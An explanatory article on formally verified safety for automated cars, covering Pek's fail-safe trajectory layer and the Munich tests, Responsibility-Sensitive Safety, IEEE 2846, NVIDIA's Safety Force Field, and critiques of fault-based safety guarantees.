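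If someone breaks a rule, the software stops assuming that this person will follow it. For example, if a driver reverses, the software extends that driver's region backwards but still assumes that everyone else drives forwards. If the programmers leave out a rule, the regions also include unlawful moves, and the car drives more cautiously than it needs to. Adding a restriction that the law does not impose is more dangerous, because the regions then exclude lawful moves.

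### States that stay safe

A path can avoid these regions for five seconds and still lead to an unavoidable crash in the sixth, so Pek requires every fallback to end in an invariably safe set. If others act within the assumptions, the car can stay free of collisions indefinitely from any state in this set, which therefore contains no inevitable collision states. The definition is recursive, in that a state is safe if a collision-free path leads from it to another safe state.

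Computing the whole set would take too long, so the software computes a smaller set from two simple conditions. The first is that the car can brake behind the vehicle ahead even if that vehicle brakes fully:

distance ≥ *v*²/2*a* − *v*ᵦ²/2*a*ᵦ + *δv*

Here *v* and *a* are the car's own speed and maximum braking, *v*ᵦ and *a*ᵦ are those of the vehicle ahead, and *δ* is the car's reaction time. Suppose the car travels at 15 metres per second behind a vehicle travelling at 10, both can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and the reaction time is 0.3 seconds. The car then needs a gap of about 12.3 metres. The condition for passive safety that Mitsch and colleagues proved would require almost 33 metres, even with no reaction time, because it allows the vehicle ahead to come back towards the car at 10 metres per second.

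The second condition is that the car has enough room to swerve into a free lane before it reaches the obstacle. The distance needed to swerve grows in proportion to speed, whereas braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a fast car can often still swerve when it is too late to brake. In one of Pek's simulations, a vehicle travelling at 13.5 metres per second cuts in 15 metres ahead of the car and brakes hard. The car is travelling at 20 metres per second and has 0.15 seconds before it must begin to swerve. Pek calls this margin the time-to-react, which is how long the car can continue as planned before a safe way out is no longer guaranteed.

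The simplified set leaves out some safe states, but in one city scenario Pek showed that it was at most 3.1 metres too small, less than a car's length. Computing it took under 0.3 milliseconds.

### One planning cycle

The safety layer sits between the car's ordinary planner and the controls. The system repeats the following steps every fraction of a second.

1. The ordinary planner proposes an intended trajectory, typically about ten seconds long. It aims for comfort and progress, and assumes that other people will do what is most likely.
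2. The safety layer predicts the regions that other road users could lawfully occupy.
3. It computes the invariably safe set and finds the last point on the intended trajectory that lies inside it.
4. From that point it plans a fail-safe trajectory, a fallback that avoids all the predicted regions and ends in the invariably safe set. To save time, it plans the motion along the lane first and the sideways motion second. Each is a convex optimisation problem, in which any solution that is the best in its neighbourhood is also the best overall.
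5. If it finds a fail-safe trajectory in time, it stores this together with the part of the intended trajectory that leads up to it. The car may then drive that part. If it finds none, the car switches to the fail-safe trajectory from the previous cycle.

The layer verifies only the first part of the intended trajectory, because over ten seconds the predicted regions often grow to cover the road ahead. It usually finds a fallback for that first part, and by the time the car has driven it, new measurements have shrunk the regions again. Most fail-safe trajectories are therefore never used. If the car does have to follow one, the layer keeps checking new proposals and returns the car to normal driving as soon as one passes.

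Pek proves by an induction like the one for PASSAVOID that the car always has a safe motion available. The car starts in an invariably safe state, such as parked in a safe place, and its first fail-safe trajectory is to stay there. In each later cycle, the car either gets a new fail-safe trajectory or follows the old one, which is still valid because the earlier prediction included every lawful move by others. The old trajectory is stored in a separate backup memory, so it remains available even if the planner crashes.

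PASSAVOID's fallback only has to avoid collisions until the robot stops, but Pek's fallback must also ensure that lawful traffic can't hit the car afterwards. In a left turn across oncoming traffic, for example, the car may stop before or after the intersection but not in the middle of it.

The same requirement rules out pulling into a fast lane and braking to a halt, which passive safety allows. In a lane change that Pek reconstructed from recorded traffic, a driver approaching from behind in the left lane did not yet have to keep a safe distance from the automated car and could lawfully accelerate. The layer therefore let the car begin the lane change only with a fallback that led back into the right lane, where the driver following the car did have to keep a safe distance. Once the layer had verified that the left lane had enough room, it let the car complete the manoeuvre.

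Like the monitors of Mitsch and colleagues, the safety layer can supervise any planner. Only this layer needs certification, so manufacturers can update or replace the planner freely. Pek, Koschi and Althoff say their prototype modules are a few thousand lines of code, short enough for formal verification tools to check. TUM's *Formal Methods for Active Trajectory Verification*, a project with Ford, also aims to check trajectories while the car is driving.

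Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, add that if a collision occurs, they can prove another road user broke the rules. This follows only if the sensors, map and software were all working correctly, which an investigator would have to establish first.

### The Munich experiments

In August 2018, Pek carried out 127 experiments with a BMW 7 Series on a closed test site near Munich. For safety, foam dummies replaced stationary cars and pedestrians, and all moving road users were simulated. In some runs, Pek deliberately made the planner produce bad trajectories, with random target speeds and weaving, and ignore an obstacle in the car's path. In the runs that Pek describes in detail, the safety layer took over at the last moment, and the car stopped or swerved in time. The hardest swerve, to avoid a pedestrian,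 reached a sideways acceleration of 4.8 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity. These runs are good evidence that a real car can follow the fail-safe trajectories, but they could not test whether real people stay within the predicted regions.

Pek then recorded real traffic in and around Munich and tested the software on the recordings. The scenes were a left turn, a lane change and a pedestrian crossing the road, all situations in which many urban accidents happen. In the left turn and the pedestrian scene, the layer also supervised a planner that ignored all other road users. It still prevented every collision, although in the left turn it had to brake at up to 6 metres per second squared. The other road users in these tests followed their recorded paths and could not react to the simulated car.

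Another experiment used a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error, on a simulated three-lane highway with about 50 other vehicles. Every 3.5 seconds the agent chose whether to keep its lane or move left or right, and the layer allowed only choices that kept it in an invariably safe set. The agent had no collisions in ten simulations of just over eight minutes each. When Pek switched the layer off, the same agent crashed in nine of the ten, 30 to 412 seconds after the start.

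The layer clearly worked in these simulations, but the comparison probably exaggerates how much it would help an agent trained without it. This agent appears to have trained with the layer, since Pek notes that it did not have to learn to avoid collisions. If so, it had little chance to learn what to do without the layer.

To find out how often the layer would intervene in ordinary traffic, Pek had a person drive a 17-kilometre route between Munich and Unterschleißheim four times on an afternoon in March 2019. There was no automated planner, so Pek used the driver's current motion, continued for six seconds, as the intended trajectory. Pek ran the safety layer on the recordings and analysed the drive with the most interventions, which lasted 21 minutes. Of 6,157 attempts to verify the driver's motion, 101 failed. The thesis reports a success rate of 98.55%, but its counts work out to 98.36%.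 Pek examined each failure and judged 47 justified and 54 unjustified.

| Reason for the failure | Number | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| Large uncertainty in the sensor data | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the lane | 3 | Yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the software | 33 | No |
| Optimisation program failed to find a solution | 14 | No |
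| Another vehicle drove off the mapped area | 7 | No |

The layer made almost five attempts per second, so a failure rate of 1.6% meant one failure every 12 or 13 seconds on average. But the failures came in clusters. All seven in the last row happened when a single vehicle turned into a car park. The layer had no map of the car park, so it could not apply any lane rules and predicted that the vehicle might go almost anywhere.

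Pek reports no case in which the layer classified an unsafe situation as safe. This is true by definition, because the analysis counted a situation as safe if it met the legal safety specification. The drive therefore measured how cautious the layer is, but not how many crashes it would prevent.

On this drive, the prediction took 20 milliseconds on average and the fail-safe trajectory another 16. That is fast enough for a car that updates its picture of its surroundings about five times a second, but much slower than the rate in TUM's press release. *The accident preventers* (2020) says the software evaluates the sensor data every millisecond.

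Pek also asked 31 people in a driving simulator to compare two versions of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. They felt significantly safer with the version that had the safety layer in four of five highway scenarios, and rated it significantly more comfortable in three. But that version also received information about vehicles cutting in, which the ordinary version ignored, so some of the improvement may have come from that information rather than the verified fallback.

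### The pedestrian looking at his phone

In one of the recorded scenes, a man looking at his phone walks along the pavement just ahead of the car, then suddenly crosses the road. Under Pek's specification, pedestrians may not cross in front of passing vehicles, so the prediction would normally have left out his crossing. The layer could then have approved driving past him at normal speed, and hitting him would not have violated legal safety. Pek acknowledges that a fatal accident can occur if the prediction does not include such behaviour.

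Pek therefore removed the assumption for this pedestrian while the pedestrian was still on the pavement. The predicted region now extended across the road, and the fail-safe trajectory kept the car behind him. When the planner next proposed a trajectory that would have hit him, the layer rejected it and slowed the car. The car sped up again after he had crossed.

The layer automatically drops an assumption once somebody has violated it, but this may be too late to prevent a collision. A car that is driving at 8 metres per second, takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 6.4 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 5 metres ahead, the car will hit them at about 17 km/h, even if the software detects the violation immediately.

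Pek suggests that a separate program could decide when to drop an assumption in advance. Such a program would have to guess what people are about to do, which the set-based prediction was designed to avoid. The pedestrian's safety would then depend on a program that the proof does not cover.

Several of the UK academics who commented on the 2020 paper in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm* doubted that a car could make this decision well. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, wrote that a car's sensors cannot tell whether someone is looking at a phone, and that this is only one of very many ways pedestrians behave unexpectedly. Ron Chrisley, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, asked whether the assumption should be dropped only near a registered school, and what should happen where there are many children but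 no school. He saw no reason to believe that the system could tell children from adults.

In the recorded scene, the fallback prevented the car from passing the man until he had crossed, and a car that treated everyone on a busy pavement this way would hardly move. Designers therefore can't avoid these decisions by dropping the assumption for every pedestrian. They have to decide which violations are likely enough to plan for, as Vanholme did with drivers who speed or indicate without having priority. That decision determines who is protected, and it requires evidence about how people behave as well as knowledge of the law.

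### Other objections and the replies to them

Critics have also argued that the method is too cautious even when everyone obeys the rules. Benjamin Heydecker, a professor of transport studies at University College London, wrote that it leads to low speeds and stop-and-go driving because it does not anticipate what others will do. He thought it might suit slow vehicles in pedestrian squares, or roads reserved for automated cars. John McDermid, who directs an autonomous systems safety programme at the University of York, pointed out that in one of the paper's experiments the car was on a fail-safe trajectory more than half the time. He expected this to make the car a nuisance to other road users, and potentially unsafe.

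Althoff, by contrast, said in TUM's press release that the layer did not reduce driving performance in the simulations. The Munich drive partly supports him, because the layer accepted most of what an ordinary driver did. However, that car never had to carry out a fallback, and the scenes in the paper were chosen because they were critical. Neither the drive nor the scenes reliably show how smoothly a car under the layer's control would drive through an hour of normal traffic.

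Better rules would remove some of the caution. A third of all failures on the Munich drive occurred because the software had no right-of-way rules and so predicted that vehicles would turn in front of the car. These rules are harder to include than a speed limit because they depend on where each driver intends to go. A complete map would have prevented the failures at the car park, but roads change, and the software has to detect when its map is out of date.

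Almost all the commentators criticised the reliance on lawful behaviour. Chrisley wrote that it would be "cold comfort" to a victim's family to hear that the car had not strictly caused a collision that it could have avoided. McDermid thought that the public would not ultimately accept a car that kept to its trajectory because the other driver was at fault. The Munich researchers can reply that their software drops assumptions about people who violate them and tries to reduce the harm if a collision has become unavoidable. These measures probably help in many cases, but neither is part of the guarantee. Pek and Althoff themselves criticise RSS for assuming that others follow common-sense rules, which they may not do, and the same criticism applies to legal safety.

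Chrisley also objected that the system seemed to restrict the automated car to lawful trajectories, even where a harmless breach of the rules would prevent a serious crash. Pek considered such a case in the simulation with the vehicle cutting in. When an obstacle blocked the left lane, the car could avoid a collision only by using the hard shoulder. Pek recommended allowing this in emergencies and called on legislators to adapt the rules. The designers can add the shoulder to the permitted lanes without changing the proof, so the difficulty is more legal than technical.

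Sharkey's complaint that the researchers had tested everything in simulation is fair for the 2020 paper, although Pek had already tested the layer in a real car on the test track. Harold Thimbleby, a computer scientist at Swansea University, objected that the paper contained mathematics but no algorithm. The thesis sets out the algorithms step by step, which answers part of his objection, but proving something about an algorithm does not prove it about the program that runs in a car.

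Perception errors are a more serious problem, because the proof begins with a list of road users and their measured positions. McDermid noted that sensors can mistake one kind of object for another, as happened with an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, or two vehicles for one. If the planner and the safety layer use the same sensors, as he thought likely because of cost, both will make the same mistake, and the layer will approve a path through somebody it has not detected.

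The layer allows for errors in measured positions and speeds by treating each measurement as a range. In the experiments, Pek derived these ranges from the standard deviations that the car's tracking software estimated. If a range extends only one standard deviation either way and the errors follow a normal distribution, the true value lies outside it almost a third of the time. Wider ranges would make the guarantee more reliable but would also enlarge the predicted regions, and large uncertainty already caused 18 of the 101 failures on the Munich drive.

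## The case for guaranteeing only that the car is not responsible

Traffic law requires drivers to keep a safe distance from the car ahead, but usually doesn't specify the distance in metres. After a crash, courts ask whether each driver met the duty of care, which in tort law (the law of compensation for harm) requires people to take reasonable care when they could hurt others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried to turn this duty into formulas that a car can check as it drives. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is meant to guarantee that a car following it will never cause an accident, although other people may still crash into it.

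Like the Munich researchers, they wanted a proof because test driving would take too long. Human driving leads to roughly one death per million hours, and they thought society would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing this on the road would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, wrote that this would take 1,000 people 114 years of driving day and night.

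### Three aims and five rules

RSS has three aims. First, its verdicts should match how people judge accidents. Second, it should permit normal driving, because an overcautious car confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. For example, hardly anyone would call the designers careless if their car changed lanes only when the gap was so large that nobody else had to adjust, but that car would never be able to change lanes in dense traffic. Third, engineers must be able to prove that a car obeys the model. This excludes any definition under which a harmless-looking action could make the car responsible for a crash much later.

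The model formalises five rules of common sense:

1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on right of way if others have not given it.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. If you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must.

The fifth rule of RSS forbids a car from driving into somebody just because that person made the first mistake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say the car should be able to compensate for "reasonable" mistakes by others. The traffic rules do not specify which mistakes are reasonable, so the model has to include assumptions about how people drive.

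### How far to stay behind

For the first rule, RSS calculates the gap a car needs if the car ahead suddenly brakes. The calculation is like the one in the Munich safety layer, except that the follower might still be accelerating at up to *A* during its response time *ρ*. It then brakes at *b* or harder, while the leader brakes at no more than *B*. If the follower is travelling at *v* and the leader at *v*ₗ, the safe distance is

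*d* = *vρ* + *Aρ*²/2 + (*v* + *Aρ*)²/2*b* − *v*ₗ²/2*B*

or zero if this comes out negative. The first two terms are how far the follower travels before it brakes, the third is its braking distance from the speed it has then reached, and the last is the leader's braking distance.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, and the follower has a response time of 0.5 seconds, accelerates at up to 3 metres per second squared and brakes at 4 or more. In the half second before it brakes, it covers 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 metres per second. It then needs 57.8 metres to stop, for a total of 68.2. A leader that brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops in 33.3 metres, so the follower needs a gap of 34.8 metres.

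The formula compares only the places where the two cars come to rest. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, points out that this is enough only if the follower's braking rate, *b*, is smaller than the leader's, *B*. The gap is then smallest either at the start or when the follower stops, so no collision can happen in between. This no longer holds if the follower brakes harder than the leader. Suppose a car at 20 metres per second brakes at 8 metres per second squared behind one at 17.3 that brakes at 6, with no response time. Each needs 25 metres to stop, so the formula requires no gap. But the follower is faster at first and gains 1.8 metres on the leader before their speeds match, so it would hit the leader if it started any closer than that. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a higher *b* for robotic cars because they can brake better than people. A designer who follows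 this advice has to check that *b* stays below *B*, or use a different formula.

### Why a car that responds properly never hits the one ahead

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous as soon as the gap is smaller than the safe distance. The follower must then make the "proper response". For *ρ* seconds it may do anything except accelerate harder than *A*. After that it must brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it stops, it may not set off while the situation is still dangerous. The leader may not brake harder than *B*. If a collision follows, whoever failed to respond properly is responsible for it.

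The proof is an induction over time, like those for PASSAVOID and the Munich safety layer. The follower starts from a safe gap. A collision can only happen after the situation has become dangerous, and when it first becomes dangerous, the gap still equals the safe distance. By definition, that is enough room for the proper response to prevent a collision. The response ends either with a safe gap or with the follower stopped until the gap is safe, so the follower next drives from a safe gap and the same argument applies again.

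This version assumes that nobody reverses. If the car in front rolls backwards down a hill into the one behind, people would blame the front car, even though the rear car has hit it "from behind". The full model therefore treats cars moving towards each other separately. Both must brake, and the one going the wrong way must brake harder. This is stricter than legal safety, which does not cover a collision with a wrong-way driver. Under RSS, a car that did not brake for a wrong-way driver would share responsibility.

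### Cutting in and giving way

Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so RSS treats a situation as dangerous only when both distances are too short. It defines the safe sideways distance much like the lengthwise one, assuming that each car drifts towards the other during the response time and then straightens up. It also adds a small margin because cars always sway a little. The required response depends on which distance became too short last. When one car follows another in the same lane, that is the lengthwise distance, and the follower has to brake. If the cars are side by side and one drifts too close to the other, it has to stop drifting.

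This is how RSS handles reckless cutting in. In an earlier example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second pulled into the fast lane 50 metres ahead of one travelling at 30, then braked to a halt. With the numbers used above, the safe distance is about 106 metres. The two cars were already too close lengthwise when the first one moved across, so it should have stayed out of the lane. Under RSS, it is responsible for the crash even though it had passive safety.

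Where routes cross, one usually has priority, and a car on the other must be able to stop before it enters the shared area. Priority does not entitle a driver to hit anybody, so if a car is stuck in an intersection after its light has turned red, a driver with a green light who has room to stop must do so.

The same applies to pedestrians. If a pedestrian is waiting at a red light, an approaching car may keep its normal speed. The car must brake if the pedestrian steps out while it still has its safe distance, but it is not responsible if the pedestrian steps out later and it cannot avoid hitting them. In a residential street, pedestrians have priority, so the car must allow for someone at the kerb setting off in any direction. With a delay of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 metres per second squared, a standing pedestrian could move half a metre before stopping, so the car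 must be able to stay outside a circle of that radius around them.

A car checks its distance to each neighbour separately. Each check limits how much the car may accelerate, so obeying the strictest limit satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed the rules to work this way. If RSS also required a car to speed up when somebody approached too fast from behind, it might have to accelerate for the driver behind and brake for the one ahead at the same time. Because the rules never conflict in this way, the induction can cover cars two at a time. It shows that if everyone responds properly, no two cars ever collide.

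### When somebody else breaks the rules

The fifth rule applies when another driver has not made the proper response. The car then predicts that this driver will carry on as before, and looks for a manoeuvre that would avoid the collision and end the danger. The manoeuvre must begin with a proper response to everyone else nearby, and the car may not brake harder than *B* or swerve harder than a set limit. If such a manoeuvre exists, the car must carry it out or share the responsibility.

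At 50 km/h, with the same numbers as before, a car needs a safe distance of about 37 metres from a pedestrian. If somebody steps out against a red light 30 metres ahead, the basic rules do not make the car responsible for hitting them. But the car can stop in about 23 metres if it keeps its speed during the response time and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, so the fifth rule requires it to stop before it reaches them.

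The guarantee does not cover this duty, though, because the manoeuvre depends on a guess about what the other driver will do next. If the guess is wrong, the car can crash while fully complying with RSS.

### The driver who brakes too hard

The formula for the safe distance also depends on a guess about how hard the car ahead can brake. Suppose the follower in the worked example keeps its 34.8 metres, but the leader brakes at 8 metres per second squared instead of 6 and stops after 25 metres. If the follower accelerates during its response time and then brakes at 4, it hits the stationary leader at about 8.2 metres per second, or nearly 30 km/h. Braking at 4.7 would have avoided the crash, so the fifth rule would help if the follower detected the leader's harder braking in time. On a slippery road, the follower might not have been able to brake any harder.

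RSS makes the leader responsible for this crash because it does not allow a leader to brake harder than *B*. Yet the leader may have stopped for a child, which is lawful and what most people would call good driving. The follower's designers had simply assumed that the leader would not brake that hard. Legal safety would require the follower to leave enough room for any braking the law allows. RSS therefore gives a weaker guarantee than legal safety whenever *B* is lower than the hardest braking a driver might lawfully use.

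A higher *B* makes such crashes less likely but lengthens the gap. The next table shows the effect for the same two cars. The last column shows how many cars could pass along one lane per hour if each were 5 metres long and kept exactly this gap.

| Hardest braking assumed (m/s²) | Safe distance | Time gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 34.8 m | 1.7 s | 1,800 |
| 8 | 43.2 m | 2.2 s | 1,500 |
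| 10 | 48.2 m | 2.4 s | 1,350 |
| Unlimited | 68.2 m | 3.4 s | 980 |

A designer can recover some of the lost capacity by making the car react faster. Hasuo quotes values from a study by Xu, Wang and Wu that calibrated RSS on recordings of everyday driving. The values are a response time of 0.3 seconds, acceleration of up to 2 m/s², and braking of at least 4 m/s² for the follower and at most 8 m/s² for the leader. At 20 m/s, they give a safe distance of 34.1 metres, slightly less than in the first row of the table, even though the leader may brake harder.

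The safe distance also depends on the road. On a 10% downhill slope, gravity reduces the braking of both cars by about 1 metre per second squared. The follower then brakes at 3 instead of 4 and the leader at 5 instead of 6, and the safe distance grows from 34.8 to about 47 metres. A follower on a wet patch behind a leader on dry asphalt can need even more. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that the numbers can be adjusted for conditions such as rain, ice or snow. But the car must then correctly recognise the conditions under both its own wheels and those of the car ahead, and the proof assumes that it can.

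They argue that regulators should set the numbers, since these determine what every driver may assume about the others. This would at least prevent a manufacturer from choosing a low *B* to make its cars faster and then blaming whoever brakes harder.

### A standard without numbers

Engineers from several companies developed a standard for what to assume about other road users through a working group at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). The standard, IEEE 2846, was published in April 2022 and lists the assumptions that designers must at least consider in a set of common situations, such as following another vehicle or approaching an intersection. According to IEEE's June 2022 status report, Jack Weast of Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, chaired the working group until 2022, when Francesca Favaro of Waymo took over.

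The standard is about "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which IEEE's January 2022 overview defines as behaviour that is technically possible and happens at a credible or measurable rate. This differs from the definition behind legal safety, because people foreseeably do many unlawful things. The overview includes situations where pedestrians cross against a red signal and drivers ignore somebody else's right of way.

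The overview gives the limits for each situation as symbols. For example, it includes a maximum braking rate for the vehicle ahead but gives no value for it. At the time, the working group knew of only two such values in regulations. The United Nations rules for automated lane keeping classed any braking above 5 metres per second squared as an emergency manoeuvre, and German rules let a car assume that the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 10 metres per second squared. Setting *B* to 10 gives the 48.2 metres in the table.

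The working group reviewed 30 technical documents and found top speeds for pedestrians ranging from 1.8 metres per second, for people walking in a laboratory, to 12.4 metres per second, for somebody running across an intersection. Published measurements therefore don't settle which speed a car should assume either. A car that assumed only 1.8 would be unprepared for a child chasing a ball, but to allow for 12.4 at every parked van, it would have to drive through town very slowly.

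A companion document, IEEE 3321, published in April 2025, explains how to choose and check values. In May 2026 the group released the approved draft of an amendment, 2846a, which according to IEEE adds lane changes and more types of road user. According to IEEE's page on the working group, the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system and does not cover errors of perception and prediction. A manufacturer can therefore follow it and still choose assumptions that fail too often.

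IEEE (2026) lists eight active voting members: Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Qualcomm, NVIDIA, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. Neither Intel nor Mobileye is among them. The inventors of RSS thus no longer have a leading role in the group, but it still works on the question they raised, of what a car may assume about others. The list does not show whether any of these companies uses RSS in its cars.

### NVIDIA's Safety Force Field

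The chip maker NVIDIA published a model with a very similar guarantee in March 2019. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) starts from the single principle that everyone in traffic should begin a safety procedure, usually braking while following the road, before it is too late.

In the model, each vehicle has a "claimed set" of all the places it could occupy at each future moment if it braked at least as hard as the safety procedure requires and at most as hard as physically possible. Whenever two claimed sets are about to overlap, both vehicles must carry out the safety procedure or do something that reduces the overlap at least as well. Two cars approaching head-on must therefore both brake by the time their combined stopping distances equal the gap between them. If one car follows another, only the follower has to brake, because braking by the leader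 would not help.

If every vehicle complies, their claimed sets never overlap, so the vehicles do not collide. The proof is by contradiction. A vehicle's claimed set does not grow while the vehicle carries out its safety procedure. If two claimed sets overlapped, both vehicles would already have started their safety procedures, and from that moment neither set could have grown into the other.

RSS and the Safety Force Field treat steering differently. On ordinary roads, RSS requires a safe distance either lengthwise or sideways. Nistér and colleagues object that a car could then never edge diagonally into a slow, crowded lane, because part of it would be in front of the next car before the whole car was clear. With the numbers used earlier, RSS requires a gap of about 2.6 metres when one car follows another and both travel at 2 metres per second, so a car that followed RSS could struggle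 to merge in a traffic jam with smaller gaps. The Safety Force Field avoids this problem by evaluating both directions together. RSS does something similar in places without lanes, such as car parks, where it compares whole paths.

Nistér and colleagues are also more sceptical about evasive manoeuvres, which they warn may fail or may endanger somebody else with effects that are hard to predict. Their model lets a car swerve if this reduces the overlap at least as well as braking would, but does not impose a separate duty like the fifth rule.

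Mobileye complained in *Innovation Requires Originality* that reading NVIDIA's paper felt like looking in a mirror, and said that NVIDIA had approached it about a collaboration in 2018 before backing out. The two companies' models give nearly the same guarantee but calculate it differently. Both need a figure for how hard the car ahead can brake. NVIDIA uses the physical limit, which covers a driver who brakes hard for a child but requires a longer following distance.

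### The crash that nobody is responsible for

The fourth rule of RSS lets a car assume a maximum speed for people and vehicles it can't see. Without that limit, a car waiting to turn out of a side street beside a tall building could never go, because someone might be approaching at enormous speed behind the building. In return, each vehicle has to keep to such limits wherever others may not see it coming.

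RSS also lets a car assume that the drivers it cannot see have been responding properly to each other. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe how this can lead to a crash. A car follows a second car on a highway at a safe distance. The second car blocks its view of a third, which is standing still further ahead. The second car doesn't brake and swerves around the stationary car at the last moment. The follower now has too little room to stop, and if traffic beside it prevents it from swerving, it hits the stationary car.

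The follower could have prevented this by always keeping enough distance to stop for a hidden obstacle. At 30 metres per second, with braking of 10 metres per second squared, that distance is 45 metres even with no response time. Drivers on busy highways often keep much less, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues decided the requirement would be too strict.

The follower is not responsible, because it was entitled to assume that the middle car would brake for anything in its way. The driver of the stationary car may have done nothing wrong. The middle car drove badly, but it did not touch either car, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say it is unclear whether it can be blamed for the collision. So when views are blocked, two cars can collide without either being responsible.

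If everyone follows the rules, no collision occurs even when one car blocks the view between two others, because the middle car would have braked in time. The proof is by induction on the distance between two road users. Two that are very close can see each other. If a third blocks the view between two that are farther apart, it is closer to each of them than they are to each other, and it responds properly to both. The two then behave as if they could see each other. This argument covers only views blocked by another road user. Near buildings and fences, avoiding collisions depends on drivers keeping to the assumed speed limits.

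### Checking the logic

Hasuo restated RSS so that logicians and programmers could work with it. In his version, each rule consists of a condition that a car can check immediately, such as whether it is at a safe distance, and a proper response that will keep the car safe if the car starts it while the condition is true. The response must avoid collisions, assuming other drivers respect the five principles, and must also respect those principles itself so that other drivers can rely on the car. Only the first requirement has a mathematical proof; the second still rests on an informal argument because nobody has defined the principles precisely enough.

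If at every moment a car either satisfies the condition of some rule or is carrying out a response that began while such a condition held, it never collides with anyone who respects the principles. Applying this theorem to a whole journey requires a rule for each of the many kinds of situation the car could meet. Hasuo therefore recommends using RSS like the Munich safety layer, as a supervisor that takes over from the ordinary driving software with the proper response when a condition is about to fail. Naumann, Lauer and Stiller (2018), in *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic*, had already divided the work similarly, with one planner that assumes others will cooperate and another that ensures the car never causes a collision. In situations that no rule covers, Hasuo's supervisor leaves the ordinary software in control, and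 the guarantee no longer applies.

Roohi and colleagues found a gap in the original proof when they tried to write it out for a computer. The safe distance formula uses each car's exact current speed, but sensors report speeds with a delay. A car that applies the formula to old data can detect the danger too late and crash. Hasuo's definition of the response time seems to solve this for a single lane, because it starts when the leader begins braking and so includes the delay. However, a longer response time requires a longer safe distance. In the worked example, adding a delay of 0.2 seconds to the original half second raises the distance from 34.8 to about 42.5 metres.

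With delays, two cars may also identify different moments as the start of a dangerous situation. Roohi and colleagues therefore left open whether every accident has at least one responsible party, even on a straight road with nothing blocking the view. They considered nine programs for checking such systems automatically, and none could express the question. Hasuo suggests using theorem provers that a person guides, such as KeYmaera X, the successor to the prover Mitsch and colleagues used for their robots.

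Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, translated several RSS rules into a logic of obligations, which distinguishes what an agent does from what it ought to do. They found the third rule incomplete because if drivers can only receive right of way and nobody has to give it, traffic stands still. Drivers as a group therefore need a duty to let somebody go. They left out the rules on visibility and evasion because they considered them too vague. The one-line versions of those rules are vague, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also define both formally.

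Shea-Blymyer and Abbas mainly object to checking neighbours one at a time. Under RSS, a car is responsible only for collisions it is involved in. But a driver who repeatedly brakes for no reason can make the car behind do the same, until a third car hits the second. In their logic, failing to refrain from something you could refrain from is the same as doing it. They conclude that RSS permits cars to facilitate accidents between others.

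The formal argument proves less than the example suggests. In this logic, an agent brings something about only if its action guarantees the result whatever anyone else does, and the third driver could have kept a longer distance. If everyone followed RSS, the pointless braking would cause no collision. On real roads, however, many people follow too closely, and most people would consider a driver who knows this and keeps braking at least partly to blame. The same problem arises when a car swerves around a stationary one and leaves the next driver to hit it. RSS could include a duty not to endanger others in these ways, but a car would then have to account for how all the vehicles around it affect one another, instead of checking them in pairs.

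## The case for a duty to avoid crashes that others start

Drivers often prevent crashes that would have been somebody else's fault. They wait at a green light while a cyclist runs the red one, and they slow down when a ball rolls into the street because a child may follow it. Legal safety does not require a car to anticipate either event, since the cyclist and the child would be breaking the rules. The fifth rule of RSS requires cars to avoid other people's crashes where they can, but the RSS guarantee does not cover that rule. Critics of both standards argue that a car should do at least what a competent human driver does, whoever made the first mistake.

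Without this duty, replacing human drivers with automated cars could increase crashes. Suppose one driver in a thousand pulls out of a side street without looking, and drivers on the main road brake in time in nine of every ten such cases. One manoeuvre in ten thousand then ends in a crash. If cars that avoided only their own mistakes replaced the drivers on the main road, there would be ten times as many crashes, none of them the cars' fault. Real systems also brake for people they have seen breaking a rule, so the increase would be smaller, but the guarantee of legal safety does not limit it.

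Assigning fault correctly also does nothing for the injured person. When a car hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian suffers nearly all the harm, which the car could often have prevented by slowing down a little earlier.

### Safety without reference to blame

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, build this objection into the definition of safety. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), they define a loss as any adverse outcome, from injury to damaged property, and add that "allocation of blame does not affect whether a loss occurred". The car industry usually follows ISO 26262, a standard that defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen instead call a vehicle acceptably safe only if it meets every constraint in a set, which typically includes low overall risk and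 can include constraints from law and ethics.

A technology that halved road deaths but doubled pedestrian deaths would have an excellent overall record, and many people would still reject it. Legal safety could also shift risk onto pedestrians, because it protects people as long as everyone follows the rules, and pedestrians sometimes step into the road by mistake.

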